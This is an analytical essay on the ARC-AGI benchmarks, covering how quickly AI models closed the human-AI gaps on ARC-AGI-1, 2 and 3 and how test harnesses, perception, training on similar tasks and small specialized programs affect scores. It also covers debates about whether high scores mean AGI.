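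Claude Opus 5 was the first model to get far into the games. It nearly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record after two weeks and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even a system able to finish the games to need much more exploration than people do. It found instead that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain the sudden rise, since a small gain in understanding a game can raise a model's score from almost nothing to nearly full marks.

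Astra used its moves efficiently but was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The December contest had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, also without internet access. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, 1.4 points ahead of Chen's entry. The same group had won a trial contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture, so the program could skip useless ones. The two contests used different hidden games, and contestants build their programs specifically for these tests, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

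### What people concluded while the gaps were open

When scores on ARC-AGI-1 were still low, Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled. After the 2025 contest, in which the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". But it also expected the new methods for refining a model's answers to push AI reasoning further in 2026, which they did.

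ARC Prize was equally firm about the games, a few of which it previewed in July 2025. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes it as saying, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." A month later, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reported "a clear divide" between people and machines in how efficiently they turned what they saw into a strategy. When ARC Prize published the results of its human testing in April 2026, it repeated that AGI had not arrived and cited the data as evidence.

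These statements are quite defensible as descriptions of the systems of the day, but they don't predict how long the gap would last. The April 2026 technical report came closer to a prediction. It said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, and that reasoning models could automate work only in fields where they already had plenty of knowledge and could check their answers exactly.

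GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score five months later doesn't refute this, since learning a small game isn't a paradigm shift. In December, according to Faisal, the ARC Prize team cited AI proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as evidence of what AI could do once people had stated a problem formally. The team said the remaining gap was inventing new ideas. Its account of what AI lacks has therefore narrowed with each version of the test.

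In May, ARC Prize also tried to find out why the models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and used coding agents to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. According to The Decoder, there were 160 runs. The most common fault was that a model noticed what each key did but never understood the game as a whole, as happened to Opus 4.7 with the paint. The models also mistook the games for old ones. GPT-5.5 thought that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result.

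OpenAI and Anthropic had models that largely overcame these faults within two to four months, although this careful diagnosis could easily have been read as evidence of a deep limitation. Knowing in detail how a system fails did little to help predict how long its successors would keep failing.

In July the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% "scandalously bad and scandalously good". He thought it was terribly low for a system that could work on research mathematics, since he believed people reliably score above 90%. That belief is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's own data. But the score was also about 20 times that of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, and he wrote that the test would be saturated by the end of the year if one extended the line on the chart.

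He was right, at least for the Provider Adapter, with nearly four months to spare. The method deserves less credit than the result, because anyone extending a straight line from 0.37% to 0.43% in May would have predicted a wait of centuries.

### The three waits compared

The length of each gap depends on what counts as human level. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 at its more expensive setting beat both the online workers' average of 64% and Chollet's figure of 85% for average people. For ARC-AGI-2, a convenient threshold is the 85% ARC Prize required for its grand prize, and GPT-5.4 Pro came within two points of it. On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished that level.

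| Test | Released | Roughly human-level score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | 5 years and 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | March 2026 | None at 100%; best score 81.2% | Over 8 months so far |

The waits are longer under a stricter standard. GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months after the benchmark's release, and the contest entries that passed 85% without internet access took about nineteen months. The last wait would be shorter under a looser standard, because most attempts at the public games failed, so the 62.7% that Astra scored with the Standard harness in September may already have been above what an average participant would score.

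On any of these definitions, the size of the initial gap was a poor guide to how long it would last. LLMs began close to zero on all three tests, but the gap on the first lasted about twelve times as long as the shortest one. Someone who concluded from the low scores of 2019 and 2020 that no machine would solve the puzzles for several years would have been right, but the same conclusion drawn in March 2026 would have been wrong by September.

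Each new version should also start with a large gap between people and AI, whatever the state of AI, because ARC Prize builds it from tasks that people can do and current systems can't. If a teacher sets an exam using only questions that last year's class got wrong, a similar class will get low marks this year, mostly because of the choice of questions. In the same way, a score near zero on a new ARC test confirms that the designers found a weakness. We would learn much more if the gap lasted for years while well-funded developers tried to close it, or if the designers could no longer find such tasks.

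### What three cases can support

Each wait was shorter than the last, but three intervals are too few to show that the next gap will close within weeks, and AI progress was not the only thing that changed between them. The 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 offered $20,000 in prizes, compared with $2 million in 2026. For most of the first five years, the large AI companies had no particular reason to care about the test, but by 2026 they were announcing ARC scores with their new models. ARC Prize also believes that many models had trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles, which would have shortened the wait on ARC-AGI-2.

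The length of the wait for ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the starting date. ARC Prize released three of the games in its July 2025 preview, so developers knew the format eight months before the official launch. Measured from the preview, the wait was more than thirteen months, and progress no longer appears to have sped up since ARC-AGI-2.

A sceptic can also argue that gaps on tests like these are unusually easy to close. A puzzle or game has a definite solution that a computer can check instantly, which is what developers need to train a reasoning model. Other abilities AGI might require, such as choosing a worthwhile research question, have no automatic score. If AI still lacks those abilities, AGI could be a long way off even though AI systems solve every ARC test within a year or two. ARC Prize made a similar point about its own games, which have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most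 of the real world.

That is a reasonable case for long timelines, but it rests on a theory about which abilities are hard to train, and the low scores add very little support. Without such a theory, a near-zero score on a new test was compatible with a wait of either five years or five months. The games were the least helpful of the three for estimating from low scores how much time was left to prepare. The best model was still at 0.43% in May, and by early September a model was outplaying most of the people who had finished the games.

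## Whether low scores reflected reasoning or test conditions

People who argue from low ARC scores assume that a system does badly because it lacks an ability, but it could also do badly because it receives the test in an awkward form. People see coloured pictures, while most models have received the same puzzles as rows of numbers. In the games, people can remember their thinking from a minute earlier, but for several months in 2026 some of the leading models could not. The size of the gap between people and models also depends on whether the models are compared with a typical person or the best of ten.

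### Reading a grid as a string of numbers

In the falling-cells puzzle, a person can see at a glance that the red cell in the first column will land on the blue one. A language model receives the grid row by row. Each cell comes four places after the one directly above it in a grid four cells wide, and 30 places after it in a grid 30 cells wide, or about 60 tokens if separators count as tokens. The model has to reconstruct columns and objects across those distances.

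Mikel Bober-Irizar published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* under the name anokas just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. He sorted the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids to see how much size affected models' performance. Earlier models did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,024 cells, so a model that got past that size could suddenly attempt most of the test. Grid size did not affect how well people did.

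Bober-Irizar then enlarged some puzzles by doubling every row and column, which turns each cell into a block of four and leaves the rule more or less the same. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved 39 of these puzzles at their normal size, but it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of the drop could be luck, because o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. The 39 came from a set of 57 tasks that it had solved in ARC Prize's tests and that Bober-Irizar gave it again unchanged. But the loss on that repeat was about a third, much smaller than the four fifths it lost when the puzzles were enlarged.

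Chollet had told Patel that reading the grids was not the problem, because models fine-tuned on ARC tasks parse them well. That shows a model can learn to read the kind of grid it trains on, but it is weaker evidence about models without that training, or about grids larger than a model is used to. o1-mini had already shown that it could find the rules of the enlarged puzzles, so a lack of reasoning is a poor explanation for its failures on them. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated how well earlier models reasoned and overstated o3's improvement. He also thought it reasonable to expect an AGI to cope with a bigger grid.

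In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built a small image-processing network that uses no language. It has 18 million weights and treats each puzzle as a picture to turn into another picture. They trained it only on ARC-AGI-1 material, then used test-time training on each new task. It scored 54.5% on the public evaluation set, and a combination of several networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person with two tries. Roughly half of the single network's score came from design choices suited to images, such as training it on copies of each grid at different sizes and positions.

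The same approach scored only 8% to 11% on ARC-AGI-2, although Hu and colleagues had not trained it on ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Good vision seems to help a lot when a puzzle has one rule, and much less when several rules interact. Its ARC-AGI-1 score also weakens the idea that ARC-AGI-1 measures general intelligence, because a program that can only recolour grids matched the average person.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate seeing from reasoning in models that take images as input. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that no description could give away the puzzle's rule, and then try the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids, GPT-4o's own descriptions raised its score from 8% to 20%. With descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o reached 33%, almost equal to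 Sonnet's own 34%.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed the models' failures on three sets of puzzles and attributed about 80% of the failures to misread pictures. That figure probably overstates how many failures better perception would prevent, because they attributed each failure to its first error. A model that misread a picture might have failed to find the rule even if it had read the picture correctly. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, the descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the total fell only from 44 to 37. The study also used fairly old models and no puzzles from ARC-AGI itself.

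### A typical person and the best of ten

The most thorough figures for people on ARC-AGI-1 come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), the study of 1,729 online workers mentioned earlier. Most workers got five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. They earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus. On average, they solved 64% of the evaluation tasks, or 48% counting only first attempts, and 76% of the easier training tasks. A third of the workers on the evaluation set solved everything they tried, and a sixth solved nothing. About a quarter dropped out before finishing, so the true average on the evaluation tasks could be anywhere from 56% to 69%.

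LeGris and colleagues warned that such averages measure how a paid internet worker typically performs at that rate of pay, not what people are capable of. To measure capability, they preferred to check whether anyone had solved each task. The choice of measure greatly affects the comparison with machines. The table gives their figures for the evaluation set with two attempts, including those for Ryan Greenblatt's system built around GPT-4o.

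| Solver | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At least one of about ten workers | 97.8% |
| Average worker | 60.2% |
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o system | 42.0% |

The machine scored 56 points below the share of puzzles that at least one of ten people solved, but only 18 points below a typical person. The first measure is lenient because if ten people each had a 37% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of them would succeed 99% of the time. Both figures are useful, but a fair comparison has to score people and models the same way, and a model gets no credit for puzzles that only other models solved.

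ARC Prize ran its own human tests for ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 members of the public each played about nine games in a 90-minute session at a centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and were stopped at 30. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two finished it, the designers had to revise it before including it in the test. The foundation threw out sessions from people who rushed through without trying, and it counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 moves, so the published completion rates may be slightly too high.

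The games varied a lot in difficulty. ARC Prize reports that all ten people finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI later used the records of play to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rule ARC Prize applies to machines. This is a better guide to a typical person than the "100%" in ARC Prize's announcements, but it may still understate what people could do. The median failed attempt lasted about six minutes, so many players evidently quit long before they had to, perhaps to move on to a game that would earn them the $5 bonus.

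### What the models forgot between moves

People and models got the same short prompt, and ARC Prize said that neither had an advantage in information. But people could remember their own thoughts, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. After each move, the official harness kept the move and any brief notes in the model's reply, but discarded the private reasoning behind them, including the model's plans.

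The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold roughly 40 pictures. In longer games, the model had to keep playing without a record of how the game began.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

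News reports compared these numbers with scores from a different set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official scores of GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.2%). Both official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder.

| Player | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
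| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | – | Public | 48% |

The settings therefore roughly tripled the score. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% makes the gain look fivefold. The table also does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the same games.

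Chollet responded that he would accept general settings if a company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its API users could switch them on. He would not accept harnesses that were made to solve the test or that contained knowledge of its format. The Decoder took his response as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that companies with different settings might not compete on equal terms, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

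ARC Prize added Provider Adapter scores in September but defended the Standard harness as a useful test. In that harness, the model can carry notes forward if it writes them into its replies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with those notes. GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at taking them, and developed a shorthand for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans.

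Astra's Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, its scores never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". Astra could clearly play the games, so its lower Standard scores probably reflect how well it kept notes more than how well it worked out unfamiliar rules.

### Software built for the games

The case against custom harnesses rests partly on an experiment done before the launch. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A Duke University team built one that let Claude Opus 4.6 write Python code to search and process the record of its past moves. On a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

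ARC Prize concluded that a harness that works on familiar games won't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 isn't among the three games it says the researchers targeted, so the 97.1% may have been a success on an unfamiliar game. The Duke team also reported 50.2% across the public games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where entrants supply their own scores. The three familiar games, out of 25, could account for at most 12 percentage points of that. The failure on bp35 was real, though. Few people finished that game, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it cleared six or more of its nine levels.

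The foundation also concluded that neither perception nor the text format was limiting the models, because Opus 4.6 could play through the same format with the right strategy. This is only partly convincing, since a model that processes its observations with code may have worked around its trouble with reading grids. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in several forms. The model used between 200 and 300 moves without finishing when given rows of numbers, finished in 12 to 24 when given a picture, and finished in 6 when given a picture, a written description and the ability to run code. People take about 10. Banwait ran only one trial, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

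*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a harness. Their software, also called Schema, has the model write its theory of a game as a program that predicts what each move will do. Schema checks the program against every move so far and reports any mistakes. The model can then search for a winning sequence in the program without using up moves in the real game. When the model carries out its plan, Schema stops the model as soon as something unexpected happens.

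On the 25 public games, the models Zeng and colleagues tested scored 1% to 20% in the official harness. In ordinary coding tools, which let them keep notes and run programs, they scored 45% to 62%. With Schema they scored 86% to 99%, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, finished every game in fewer moves than the human standard. The researchers concluded that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness.

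This may be too generous to the models. The researchers removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. Its score fell from 73% to 59% when it kept its theory in prose instead of code, and to 52% when nothing stopped a plan that had gone wrong. In one level, Opus 4.8 assumed it could reuse refuelling stations that work only once. It continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. A careful player would have stopped to think, which Schema made the model do. The models had much of the ability they needed, but they didn't reliably use it without help.

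Scores on the public games also call for some caution, because anyone designing a harness can study those games. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying people's moves. Schema does not replay people's moves, and it also helped GPT-6 Astra win 19 out of 21 games in a separate set of text games at medium effort, compared with 11 in a basic harness. But Zeng and colleagues did not report a score on ARC Prize's hidden games. Banwait reported that his own harness scored about 60% on the public games and 16.5% in the contest on hidden games. The contest's nine-hour limit may explain part of that drop.

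### Mistakes that more memory would not fix

ARC Prize's May 2026 study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is the best evidence that the models also reasoned badly. ARC Prize sorted their failures into three types: misunderstanding a game as a whole, mistaking it for an old one, and completing a level without learning the rule that had let them succeed.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered. In another game, ar25, it understood the mirrored movement almost at once and discovered on the second level that the mirror line could move. It then invented rules about punching holes.

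GPT-5.5 went wrong in a different way, often describing the right idea but not sticking to it. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. The default tests had not returned GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize took these descriptions from separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself more fully. They may not match exactly what the model did in the scored runs.

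The study prompted OpenAI to examine its own model's attempts, and OpenAI blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion on the harness. That explanation fits GPT-5.5's behaviour fairly well, since a model that has to work out the game again before every move might well keep changing its theory. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7 in ka59, which remembered its theory and kept to it after the evidence went against it, so a better memory would not have corrected the mistake. Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake with the refuelling stations, even though its harness gave it a full record of its moves.

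### How much of each gap the set-up explains

On ARC-AGI-3's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol started 35 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester and 87 points below a perfect score. Changing the two settings raised its score by 25 points. By this rough measure, the set-up explains most of the model's gap with a typical person, but less than a third of its gap with a perfect score, the standard that ARC Prize advertised.

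Better models account for much of the later rise in scores. On the same semi-private games with the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. By this reckoning, about three fifths of the total rise came from the model and two fifths from the set-up. The split might be different if someone had also run GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings.

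The evidence for ARC-AGI-1 doesn't allow a similar estimate. Large grids clearly hurt the models of 2024, and much of the gap disappears when models are compared with the average worker. But the released o3 received ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the same text format and scored 53% on the first and under 3% on the second. Unless the newer grids were much harder to read, most of that difference must come from the harder rules. Of the ARC-AGI versions, ARC-AGI-2 therefore gives the clearest sign of weak reasoning in its low scores, and its gap closed in about a year.

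The first step of the argument from low scores needs to be qualified, because a low score shows that a model failed when the puzzle was presented in a particular way and the model had a particular kind of memory. ARC Prize can reasonably say that a general intelligence should cope with poor conditions. But anyone using the scores to judge what AI can do in the world needs to know how the model performs in the products people use. In July 2026, ChatGPT and Codex already had the two settings that the official test lacked.

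## What a high score shows

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and its play was the best evidence yet that a model could do what the tests were designed to measure. People could also now reverse the argument from low scores. If failing the tests showed that AI lacked general intelligence, perhaps passing them showed that AI had acquired it. ARC Prize had warned against this conclusion, and there are good reasons to resist it.

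### How GPT-6 Astra played

A system can't win a hidden game by remembering it, so it has to learn the rules as it plays. The number of moves it needs is a rough measure of how much experience it takes to learn them, which is one of the quantities in Chollet's formula for intelligence. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize called "a material milestone". The designers had picked a measure on which they expected AI to stay behind, which makes the result stronger evidence of Astra's ability.

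Astra's notes give some idea of how it worked. The game s5i5 has coloured mechanisms that change length, and one of Astra's notes on it reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the note lists changes to make in order. Another note pairs each operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a second game, wa30, Astra recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Claude Opus 5 had used algebra in July to describe reflections, according to The Decoder, but ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were unusually precise. Four months earlier, the leading models had usually noticed what a key did without working out the game as a whole.

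A model may write down a rule without using it to choose its moves. Stronger evidence comes from a separate set of runs in which Astra could write and execute code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding its way around, then one for combat and another for guards that move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like building a theory of the game and testing it. The people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools, so these runs are weak evidence of how Astra compares with a person.

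A system that matches people in moves can still be far less efficient in other ways. *ARC-AGI-3* uses moves to stand in for data, time, computing power and risk, but Astra's best run cost more than 25 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human players. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, though that comparison is unfair to Astra because the price of a model covers much more than power.

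More importantly, the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out whatever Astra had already learned in training about similar games. That knowledge would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

### Practice on tasks of the same kind

Hidden test tasks prevent a model from memorizing the answers. They do less to stop a developer from giving it so much practice on similar tasks that hardly anything in the test is new. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argued that this had happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize later described a simple way to do it:

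1. A model makes up new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. The improved model goes through the same steps again, until it has practised on as many as millions of puzzles.

This is close to the brute-force practice that Chollet had told Patel might work. A model trained this way could score well on new puzzles with little of the on-the-spot reasoning they were meant to require.

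The best evidence that models had absorbed ARC material comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. But in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. It had evidently recognized the format from the grids alone.

That is good evidence of exposure, which is unsurprising for puzzles that have been online since 2019. It is much weaker evidence that Gemini would have failed without that exposure. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it had helped. They also thought that reasoning models had some real ability to adapt, and that this was why practice on merely similar puzzles could help them.

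ARC Prize tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. It also decided to discount, in its official scores, preparation for particular public games and preparation for the whole genre, such as training on thousands of similar games. It can enforce this for harnesses, because it chooses which ones to use, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The hidden games could also leak, and Lukas Donkers, one of the games' developers, pointed out in an email quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI labs could then train on them.

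### Claude Opus 5 on a different set of games

One way to check for this kind of preparation is to test a model on games its developers have never seen. In July 2026, The Decoder reported how Claude Opus 5 did on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

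ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was about ten points higher than those of Anthropic's Fable models. On Witness, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It also improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

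In one game, which used common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought one would expect these results from a model trained on data from the same genre.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the first game might not test novelty. The second could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones.

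The scoring could also explain part of the difference. ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency and gives later levels more weight, so a moderate improvement in understanding can multiply the score several times. The same improvement would raise scores less on a test without those features. Even so, a much larger gain on the famous test than on the private one is a reason to trust the famous test less as a measure of general ability.

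Ning expected the gap to shrink. He compared ARC-AGI-3 to early programming tests, which models mastered before they became useful at programming in general. If he is right, training for a test can be a step toward the broader ability, but a high score would come before that ability and so wouldn't prove that a model has it.

### Small programs with good scores

A second reason for caution is that some systems score well on the ARC tests and can do almost nothing else. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 best paper award, has 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading LLM. It starts with a guess at the output grid and some working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. CompressARC, another prizewinner, has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights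 and learns only from that puzzle.

Larger specialized models have done better. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that the company trained only on ARC data. Training it and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network was about the same size as the contest entry that Faisal reported in December, which had 76 million weights.

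Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot as a program that searches for the shortest rule that accounts for a puzzle's examples. It has no neural network. Instead, it makes random changes to candidate rules, keeps the better ones, and uses handwritten pattern-matchers for notions such as movement and counting to choose what to try. Each task takes 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

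| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | About 76% | About 17% |
| 2026 contest entry | 76 million | – | 35.7% |
| AlexNot | None | – | 13.3% |

These scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Cognizant's and AlexNot's scores are for public evaluation tasks, while the contest entry's score is from the contest's public leaderboard.

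Cognizant's network beats the average online worker on ARC-AGI-1 but can't read a sentence, so a system can score high on that test without having general intelligence in any ordinary sense. The same systems do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules interact, which suggests that the harder version was more difficult to pass by specializing. It was still possible, since the winner of the December contest scored above 90% on it with software prepared for the purpose.

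Case and Danger are more generous. They think AlexNot shows that explicit symbolic reasoning can produce some real fluid reasoning, and they adapted its method to recover known scientific equations from small amounts of noisy data. They also say many people wrongly believe ARC was designed to detect AGI, when the original test looked for the bare minimum of fluid reasoning. They compare it to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as a basic test of machine vision.

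None of this shows that Astra passed in the same way as a small specialized network. Astra is a general model that also writes software and does research mathematics, and that range is better evidence of how general it is than its score on the games.

### Whether AGI had arrived

At a briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's launch the start of an "AGI era", according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which the games don't test. OpenAI's GDPval evaluation, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer, but OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced Astra. It did report that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

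ARC Prize said the same week that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It called the model a noticeable jump in ability but acknowledged how limited its own games were.

The business professor Ethan Mollick took up the question again in November in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, after trying Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and concluded that Fable was "almost" there. He asked it to do an original study in his field, entrepreneurship. It chose a good question about the fees for registering a company, found the data and wrote the analysis. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick was criticizing the model's judgment, which the ARC games hardly test.

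On 22 November, Elon Musk greeted an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies developing self-driving cars have billions of hours of data (NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

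LeCun's point about driving is essentially Chollet's point about efficiency, that people learn a new skill from far less experience than AI does. One person objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is fair, because the comparison should include what a learner already knows, but it applies equally to a model that has read much of the internet. Another replied that driverless taxis already carry paying customers and drive better than people. That may be true on the routes they serve, but LeCun was asking for a car that can drive anywhere.

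These people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. A score on a set of grid games can't settle which definition to use. ARC Prize's definition includes any skill a human can acquire, so a machine that can't learn to drive as quickly as a teenager doesn't qualify. Mollick explicitly left out physical work, and OpenAI's definition depends on how much economic value that work has.

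### The charge of moving the goalposts

ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new test is supposed to measure what the foundation calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. An organization that releases a harder test whenever AI passes the last one can be accused of moving the goalposts.

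Chollet had already told Patel, when LLMs were still failing ARC, that even a fair solution to it would not necessarily be AGI. His later criterion for AGI, that nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, became ARC Prize's definition when it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* later called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". A forum summary of one of Chollet's talks, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), likewise says that a high score would not show that a system was AGI, because the tests measure incremental progress.

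ARC Prize's interest in invention goes back to at least November 2025, when its web page *ARC-AGI* named open-ended innovation as something only humans could do. Alberto mentioned in July 2026 that the foundation had also begun work on ARC-AGI-4. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was then 7.8%.

However, the charge is partly justified by the way ARC Prize presented its results. ARC Prize said its official leaderboard was meant to help the public sense how close the leading models were to human-level general intelligence. In April 2026, it called its data on human players "the receipt" for the absence of AGI. Readers could reasonably have expected that if the gap between human and AI scores proved AGI had not arrived, closing that gap would mean AGI was at least close.

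ARC-AGI-4 may also depart from Chollet's criterion, which concerns tasks that ordinary people find easy. A test of everyday invention, such as finding a way to fix a shelf with the wrong tools, would meet that criterion, because most people come up with small new ideas all the time. But in January 2026 Chollet and colleagues gave "paradigm-shifting innovation" as their example of what machines could not do, and very few people can do that either. If the new test requires something most people would fail at, a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability people generally have.

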